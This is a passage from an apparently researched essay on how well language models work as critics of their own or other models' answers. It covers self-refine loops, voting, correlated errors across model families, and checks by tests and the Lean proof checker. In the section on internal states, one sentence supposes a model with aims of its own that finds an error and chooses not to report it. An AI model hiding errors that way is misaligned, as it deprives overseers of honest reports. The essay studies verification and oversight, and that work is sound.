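| Model | First answer | After Self-Refine | After two-way checks |
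|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9% | 39.4% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 36.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 37.6% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 38.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 44.1% | 50.6% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 50.6% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, reasoning | 88.8% | 83.5% | 88.8% |

With Self-Refine, accuracy rose for five of the seven models, stayed the same for one and fell for the strongest. The strongest model went from 151 right answers to 142, so at least nine right answers must have become wrong. Because 88.8% of its answers were right at the start, it could improve only if it was about eight times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong.

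Turning on reasoning did more for DeepSeek-V4 Flash than any of these loops. Its first answers with reasoning were right 88.8% of the time, compared with 71.2% for its answers without reasoning after the two-way checks. For a model that answers with little reasoning, part of a loop's benefit probably comes just from thinking about the problem for longer. GPT-5.4 Mini, however, did better with the checks and no reasoning than with low-effort reasoning and no checks.

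The two-way checks repaired 40.3% of wrong answers and spoiled 4.1% of right ones. If these rates applied to every model, the checks would stop improving accuracy for models that already answered about 91% of questions correctly, which is consistent with the strongest model gaining nothing. Some of the improvement came from the tools rather than the model's own criticism.

The first two checks produced 84.6% of the total gain. Later rounds sometimes undid earlier repairs, and of the 288 wrong answers that became right at some point, 27 were wrong again at the end. A loop that always returns its last draft will therefore sometimes discard an earlier correct one.

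### Revision or more samples

A developer with a fixed budget could skip the critic and have the generator answer the same question several times. For problems with a short final answer, the usual method is to take the most common answer.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that majority voting improved accuracy more than criticism did. They tested a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised one another's answers to school mathematics problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% and a majority vote reached 88.2%. The researchers concluded that debate had helped by combining several answers, which a vote does with less computation.

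Reasoning models have not clearly reversed this. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared voting with repeated revision on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. One version of the revision prompted the model to find problems in its previous response and improve its answer. Voting did better, especially with Qwen3 and the small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model reviewed its own answer, so the result is weaker evidence about a critic in a fresh context.

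The comparison by Yang and colleagues, from October 2026, counts every call toward the budget, including the criticism. One model filled every role. The revising model could use up to four times the output allowed for a single answer, and it kept its first answer if the critic found no errors. In another method with the same limit, the model wrote three answers and chose one. The table shows the results and average cost per problem on 60 mathematics problems for the two models that ran both methods.

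| Method | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46 right, $0.051 | 31 right, $0.048 |
| Critique and revision | 48 right, $0.096 | 30 right, $0.059 |
| Three answers, model chooses | 52 right, $0.176 | 30 right, $0.156 |

For DeepSeek, generating three answers scored higher than revision but cost almost twice as much. The cost per extra right answer was about the same with either method. A majority vote over the three answers got 50 right for $0.144. With only 60 problems, none of these differences is statistically reliable. Revision gained two right answers, but one of them replaced a blank, so only one came from repairing an error.

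On 100 programming problems, revision lowered DeepSeek's score from 99 to 98 and left Qwen's at 76. DeepSeek's score fell because the critique was cut off and the final submission was empty, not because of a mistaken objection. Keeping the original program would have preserved the score of 99. Similarly, when choosing among three programs, the models often returned no valid choice. Across 500 cases with five models, the models' choices gave 376 correct submissions. Submitting the first available program whenever a model made no valid choice raised this to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most of the problem's published examples gave 453 and cost less. A revision loop should therefore keep its earlier drafts and use any outside test it has.

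Review did the most harm when the model was acting in a changing environment. In 160 tasks that involved operating several apps, Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek review its progress after every two turns and add its advice to the conversation. The number of completed tasks fell from 78 to 55. A bad revision can do lasting harm in this setting because the model can't return to an earlier state and try again.

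Two proofs of the same theorem may share no sentences, so the developer can't choose one by counting matching answers and needs some way to judge each proof. This is one reason the Olympiad pipeline is a more favourable case for a critic than problems with a numerical answer. The pipeline still does not establish that a loop of criticism and revision beats drawing more samples with the same amount of compute.

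### Review in teams of agents

Larger projects spread the loop over many instances. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes an August 2026 run in which a team of Claude agents wrote a proof of the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents split the proof into about 30,000 smaller statements. Lean can check proofs, but an agent could waste days trying to prove a false statement. Other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early.

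In one case, an agent assumed that the denominators in a certain family of series stay within a fixed limit, and another agent objected. The first agent checked the objection by working through an example. It agreed that the denominators grow without limit and dropped its planned proof, but noted that the statement it wanted to prove might still be true.

Reviewers also made mistakes. On the last day, an agent passed a false lemma. Before anyone tried to use it in a proof, a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, an agent objected to another lemma that a reviewer had passed. The reviewer rechecked its own argument and found that it had cancelled a map from both sides of an equation where this is not allowed. A few hours earlier, a Claude agent had noticed and corrected the same kind of mistake in its own work.

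These cases suggest that a second review by the same model can catch what the first one missed. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because Claude chose most of the published excerpts and Anthropic gives no count of missed errors or false alarms.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof. The agents received a list of 60 statements in advance, and a grader checked each proof they submitted to the shared project. An agent could not get a proof accepted by persuading another agent that it was correct.

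When work is first written as ordinary mathematical prose, review by the same model may come before outside checks. Anthropic reports that Claude found a new result in number theory, then had other agents review the proofs, search for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. Proving the result again is a stronger test than rereading the proof, because an agent that starts over need not follow the original argument. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist validate the work. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined it, and Claude worked with another employee to produce a version that Lean could check.

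## Errors that generator and critic share

The Claude agent that wrongly cancelled a map in its proof evidently knew the rule, since it found the mistake once another agent objected. If the model had believed that such maps always cancel, the second agent would probably have believed it too and accepted the false lemma. The usefulness of a same-model critic therefore depends on why the generator makes errors.

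### Slips and false beliefs

A slip is an error that the model is able to avoid, such as the speed of 74 km/h in the train solution. It may come from sampling a wrong token by chance or from a mistake in a long calculation, and a second run will often get the same step right.

If a model has learned something false, it tends to produce the same wrong result as generator and as critic. Suppose a car drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns at 30 km/h, and the generator gives the average speed as 45 km/h. The right answer is 40 km/h, because the car spends twice as long at the lower speed. A critic that also takes the mean of the two speeds will get 45 km/h and accept the answer. Missing knowledge has much the same effect. If the model never learned the year of a treaty, the generator has to guess it, and the critic has nothing to compare the guess with.

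In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) had five sizes of Google's PaLM 2 answer school mathematics problems and questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and then judge whether their own answers were right. Larger models were better at judging their own mathematics, but on TruthfulQA every size did about as well as random guessing. In one mathematics problem, the largest model calculated the price of two packs of razors without accounting for the second pack being free. As a critic, it accounted for the free pack and corrected the price per razor from 75 cents to 25.

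Luo and colleagues suggest that wrong answers to TruthfulQA come largely from false beliefs that also mislead the critic, while wrong answers in mathematics come mostly from lapses that the critic can catch on a second look. They did not test this explanation, and they used early models that had not been trained as assistants. They also chose each question's most common wrong answer where they could, which probably excluded many one-off lapses.

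Running the generator several times gives a rough idea of how many of its errors recur. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks from banking, law and consulting ten times each. When all ten attempts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%. Disagreement among runs of one model is a useful warning of possible error, but agreement is weak evidence that the runs are right.

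### Measuring what a critic adds

Researchers have defined two closely related measures of how much a critic improves on the generator alone. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call theirs the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f[w_g])-J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average score of generator $f$, and $f[w_g]$ is the same generator's answers, reweighted toward those critic $g$ rates highly. In the simplest case, the critic discards the answers it marks as wrong, and the gap is the resulting rise in accuracy. When one model is both generator and critic, the gap measures how much it can improve by filtering its own answers.

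On trivia questions, the gap in accuracy between filtered and unfiltered answers was close to zero for all four sizes of Qwen2 that Song and colleagues tested. The largest model was right 41% of the time, and filtering changed this by less than one percentage point. Judging an answer to a trivia question requires much the same knowledge as giving one, so the critic added little.

Sudoku should favour the critic, because checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated digits. On 4 × 4 puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model stayed at about 2%, which suggests that it could not do even this simple check reliably.

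The researchers also trained each model repeatedly on those of its own answers that it had accepted. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the models' answers became less varied. After this training, a model was less likely to produce a right answer even in many attempts at a problem. Song and colleagues suspect that the models could not recognise answers that were correct but rare, and so settled on common wrong ones. All of these were older models that had not been trained as assistants, but the same could happen to other generators trained on their own critic's verdicts.

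The result on trivia needs a qualification, because a critic can recognise some answers that the generator can't supply. This happens with some facts that fall between those the model knows well and those it has hardly seen. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged production more than recognition. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers.

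These tests gave the model a right or wrong answer to judge, whereas a filter helps only if the generator sometimes produces the right answer itself. This may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Davidson and colleagues also found that after they replaced an answer in the training data, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A critic with this problem might approve a report that names a company's former chief executive as the current one.

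Lu and colleagues use verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. If the generator is right with probability $p$, and the critic accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $a$ of wrong ones, then

$$\text{gain}=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)a}-p$$

Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time, and the critic accepts 95% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the critic accepts on average 57 right ones and 28.4 wrong ones, so 57/85.4, or 66.7%, of accepted answers are right. The table shows how the gain over the generator's 60% changes with the critic's false acceptance rate.

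| Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60.0% | 0 points |
| 71% | 66.7% | 6.7 points |
| 30% | 82.6% | 22.6 points |
| 0% | 100% | 40 points |

A critic that accepts everything has a gain of zero, however high its overall accuracy.

Verifier gain estimates the improvement if the generator can retry without limit until the critic accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues compared this estimate with actual results for 144 pairs of models and found it more accurate with ten attempts than with three. The estimate assumes that the generator can sometimes solve the problem. If a false belief makes the generator wrong every time, the critic can only reject further attempts or wrongly accept one.

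### Smaller gains from self-checking

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks covering logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, competition mathematics, common sense and specialist science. In the main comparison, 21 post-trained models judged their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families.

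Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, slightly more when the critic was another model from the same family, and most when the critic came from a different family. More accurate models did not gain more from checking their own answers. As critics, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and others in their family than weaker models did, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

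One study tested whether similar models make worse critics of each other by measuring how closely their solutions matched in wording and content. Critics accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's. This held even between model families, so choosing a critic from a different family does not guarantee that it reasons differently.

Post-training raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 generators by 35.4%, but the models then accepted more of their own wrong answers. They gained less from self-checking, while the gains from using them as critics of other model families increased.

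Lu and colleagues attribute this to the checking that reasoning models already do while solving a problem. If these checks work, the generator has already corrected most of the errors it can recognise, and the critic mainly receives errors that the model is bad at detecting. A low gain would then partly reflect a better generator. Lu and colleagues counted phrases as signs of checking, and these also appeared in 73% of outputs from the DeepSeek-R1 family. However, the phrases don't show whether the checks caught any errors, and the model families differ in other ways too.

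Checking also produced larger gains on school mathematics, competition mathematics, Sudoku and logical formulas than on tests of common sense or specialist knowledge. Gains were smaller on matrix multiplication too, because there is no simple shortcut for checking every number in the result. These differences were clearest when a different model did the checking. Self-checking produced little gain on any task.

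### Wrong answers that stay accepted

The strongest evidence of shared errors comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used five question sets to test six small open models that can read both images and text. Each model answered each question, then judged its own answer in a fresh context containing the image and the question. The critics accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average, and nearly half of all their verdicts were wrong.

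A critic that accepts almost everything would also accept many of its own errors, so Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge wrong answers from all six, without being told which model wrote each answer. They adjusted for how lenient each critic was and how easy each model's errors were to miss. The odds that a critic accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

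Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. For example, if a critic accepts 60% of other models' errors, its odds of accepting one are 1.5 to 1. If the odds are 2.3 times higher for its own errors, it accepts about 78% of them, and if they are 8.5 times higher, about 93%. Every answer appeared in a fresh context with no indication of its author, so self-attribution bias can't explain this difference.

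The team then tested whether critics simply agreed with whatever answer they saw. Each model retried the problems it had got wrong, without seeing its first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the first error or was compatible with it. Hiding the answer therefore prevents a critic from simply agreeing with it, but usually doesn't correct the misreading of the image.

The errors also persisted through repeated feedback. The generator could revise its answer after each verdict in a five-round loop. Depending on the collection, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers were still wrong but accepted at the end, and only 1.5% to 5.9% became right. Average accuracy over all questions fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop also made some right answers wrong.

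These numbers are probably close to a worst case. The models had only a few billion parameters, and many of the questions depended on fine visual details. On general images, five models accepted wrong answers at rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower. A frontier model checking a written argument is more capable and has more material to check.

### Why mathematics fares better

Same-model critics have worked much better in mathematics, for example in the Olympiad pipeline and DeepSeekMath-V2. Zou and colleagues found one of the largest gains with GPT-5.4 Mini, whose accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition rose by 63.3 percentage points when it ran two-way checks.

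One likely reason is that a proof shows its steps, and a critic can test each of them. An answer such as "left lung" gives only a conclusion, so the critic has to interpret the whole image again. Mathematics also offers many ways to expose a false belief. Suppose a critic wrongly accepts 45 km/h as the average speed for a trip out at 30 km/h and back at 60 km/h. It can test this with a distance of 60 km each way. The car then covers 120 km in three hours, which gives 40 km/h. This test can expose the false rule even if the critic had accepted it until then, as long as the critic accepts the calculation over the rule.

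The successful systems also had help that the medical critics lacked. The two-way checks used software for exact calculation. DeepSeekMath-V2's critic was trained with experts' judgments of proofs, so its verdicts drew on knowledge from outside the generator. The Olympiad pipeline used much stronger models and had them write long reports, whereas the studies that found little gain from self-checking mostly asked smaller models for a simple verdict.

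Even so, a high score on problems a model can solve is weak evidence about its errors on problems it can't. All three models in the Olympiad pipeline failed on the same problem. When checking difficult university proofs, GPT-5.5 still accepted more than a quarter of the flawed ones. The evidence from mathematics shows that a same-model critic can remove many errors when the work allows concrete checks, but it gives no reason to think that the remaining errors are random.

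### Errors that different models have in common

If a model is likely to miss its own errors, using a different model as the critic helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, when random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set, with more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, when random choice would give 13%. Some of this agreement may come from tempting options or mistakes in the answer key, which would affect any model.

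Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did accurate models, even from different companies. On the first set of questions, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while a typical increase in the accuracy of just one model in the pair added more than 5. Companies that want the best available critic will therefore tend to choose one that makes errors similar to those of their own best generator.

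Adding more critics helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine models whose combined verdicts carried about as much information as 2.18 independent verdicts. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Even a very different kind of model can make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied classifiers that return only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. When one of these classifiers was most confident and wrong, language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Rao and Callison-Burch counted a verdict as wrong when it differed from human ratings, some of which may have followed conventions that nobody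 had explained to the models.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the work of AI agents met a list of requirements, and on average their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The errors may still be correlated, because two critics that each made independent random errors on 20% of items would both be wrong on only about 11% of the items that either got wrong. But an overlap of about 20% leaves many errors that a second critic could catch.

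Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, clarify how accuracy and similarity combine. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$FA=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose the generator and critic each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% do. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each model's error rate to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. In this example, the improvement in accuracy helps more than the drop in correlation.

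The correlations in the example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who used simple classifiers to read the activations of 15 open models. For pairs from the same family, the average correlation was 0.36 and the shared error, meaning the share of false claims that both models accepted, was 9.8%. For pairs from different families, the correlation was 0.26, but the shared error was still 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, shared error was slightly higher across families than within them. The models judged fixed statements with reasoning turned off. The researchers note that errors may be more closely related when one model judges another's writing.

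They also devised a test that detects some shared errors without knowledge of the right answers. The test gives each model two opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. Suppose that, in 100 such pairs, both models accept the false statement ten times, and in six of these cases both also accept the true one. The test then shows that both models accept at least 6% of the false statements. It misses the other four cases because at least one model rejects the true statement, so that model's answers are wrong but consistent.

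### A critic from another family

These results suggest that using a critic from a different model family will remove some shared errors but leave many others, though the benefit can still be worthwhile. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that models from several families chose better among DeepSeek-V3.2's answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 itself did on all seven benchmarks. That comparison combined several models' judgments, so it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing one critic with another.

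Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested different critics on the 30 pieces with planted errors from the earlier experiments on context. One fresh review by the generator's own model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the generator's model. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a capable reviewer rather than because it differed from the generator. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the generator's own model.

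Song also found that the errors caught by the generator's model overlapped by 41.2% with those caught by GPT-5.4, while the errors caught in two reviews by the generator's model overlapped by 52.2%. The same doubts about the records of the generator's reviews apply here. The errors were also planted, and a model may find planted errors easier to spot than its own.

A critic from a different model family is most useful against errors that come from one model's particular training. It will probably still miss widespread misconceptions and mistakes in sources that both companies used for training. Using one also means paying a second provider or running a second model, and may mean sending confidential work to another company or accepting a weaker critic.

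### A check that could refute the answer

Changing the critic's task can help even if the model stays the same. A developer can ask the critic for an observation that would distinguish an answer from another possible answer, instead of asking whether the answer is right. Jin and colleagues do this with MirageCheck, which rechecks answers that the critic has already accepted.

Suppose the generator places a shadow on a scan in the left lung. A fresh run, without access to that answer, places the shadow in the right lung. The model turns the disagreement into a neutral question about which side of the chest contains the shadow. Another run receives only the scan and that question, and records an observation. Finally, the model receives the observation, along with both answers in random order, and selects the answer that the observation supports. The generator's answer stays accepted only if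 the observation supports it.

With MirageCheck, critics accepted an average of 39.5% of wrong answers across the five collections, compared with 58.9% for the best rival method. That is a reduction of 19.4 percentage points, though the paper elsewhere gives it as 14.6. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose from 57.8% to 61.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the critics were still poor even with MirageCheck.

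The method prevented the drop in accuracy that ordinary self-checking had caused in the five-round loop, but it did not improve the answers. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start. The share of initially wrong answers that the critic accepted at some point in the loop fell from 87.7% to 42.7%.

MirageCheck needs several extra runs for each accepted answer and sometimes revokes a correct acceptance. An early version caught 23.9% of false acceptances but also overturned 12.1% of correct ones. The same model still chooses the question and makes the observation. If the model can't see the shadow, or wrongly judges that both sides look the same, a neutral question won't fix that.

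*VeriHarness* applies a similar idea to office tasks, where the critic can look for evidence in files. In its example, all the generator's attempts at a report give a company's revenue in dollars, but they disagree on whether it is 100 million or 120 million. One run of the model compares the conflicting numbers with the source documents and finds that the lower one comes from an old draft. A separate run checks the points on which the attempts agree and finds that the currency should be euros, an error that a vote could not have caught because every attempt used dollars.

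With the same model in every role, this method raised average scores over a single attempt by 6.2 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. A critic with the same files and tools, but without the instructions on how to look for errors, achieved only about half the gain in choosing the best attempt. People wrote many of these instructions, including one to check whether a growth rate covers the years in its label, so some of the method's strength comes from human knowledge of how such work goes wrong.

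The method is expensive because it uses ten attempts per task before any checking begins, and Zhang and colleagues spent roughly $4 per attempt (more than $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts). It also can't correct mistakes in the source files, and it is likely to miss errors that nobody has thought to look for.

### Access to the model's internal states

A model's activations sometimes contain information about an error that its written report leaves out. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) built a critic that uses this information by adding a small set of trainable weights to a model whose own weights stayed fixed. The added weights process the model's internal states while it writes an instruction to a software tool, then identify any detail in the instruction that the user never supplied.

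For example, a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date, and the model invents one to complete the booking. The critic can report "ungrounded: date" before the booking goes through. On tasks like those used in its training, it had an AUROC of 0.966 and named the exact invented detail more than 80% of the time. A separate model of about the same size, trained on the same examples but without access to the internal states, had an AUROC of 0.915.

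The advantage was less certain with a different base model and unfamiliar tasks, where the two critics scored 0.649 and 0.630. Both results come from small models and one narrow kind of error. The method also requires access to the model's weights and thousands of labelled examples, which rules it out for most users of commercial systems.

The critic works only if the base model internally represents that something is missing, and a false belief may look the same inside the model as a true one. When Gorbett and colleagues read activations instead of answers, the share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The drop came almost entirely from the readings being more accurate, and the remaining errors were at least as closely correlated as before.

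A detector trained to find shared errors among claims that two models had accepted reached an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar kinds of claims, but only about 0.65 on new ones. Access to a model's internals might also matter because a model with aims of its own might find an error and choose not to report it.

### Tests and proof checkers

Running a program can reveal an error that no model has detected. The result of a test does not depend on the critic's judgment, but a model often chooses what to test and which result to expect. If the model misinterprets the task, it may write both a faulty program and a test that the program passes.

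In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) found that tests written after faulty code detected only 14% of faults, significantly less than tests written independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models were given a faulty program, only 2.98% of the tests they wrote failed on that program and passed on the corrected version. Many of the other tests treated the faulty behaviour as correct. Developers can reduce this problem by having a fresh instance write tests from the task description before it is given the code.

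A fresh instance can still misread the description. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid tests written by language models and found that 28% checked for behaviour nobody had requested. If the generator and the test writer make the same wrong assumption about an ambiguous sentence, the program will pass the tests. Tests written by the person who wants the program are a better safeguard, but they take time to write, and even good tests cover only some of the possible inputs.

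An agent may also fail to repair an error that a test reveals. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten AI agents that worked through a command line. They almost always checked their solutions, and when a check indicated an error, it was right 92.7% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed the agents' checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they correctly detected.

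Formal proof checkers give much stronger assurance. Lean rejects a false step even if both models accept it. But the argument must first be translated into a form that Lean can check, which took a team of agents for Fermat's Last Theorem. Business reports and medical diagnoses usually have no complete set of formal rules to check against.

Even a valid formal proof may prove the wrong statement. In Lean, for instance, dividing a number by zero gives zero by convention. If a model doesn't account for this, it may write a formal statement that differs from the intended theorem when a denominator is zero, and a critic from the same model may miss the difference. Lean will still accept a valid proof of the formal statement, so someone who understands the original theorem has to compare the two versions. This is usually manageable because the statement and definitions are much shorter than the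 proof.
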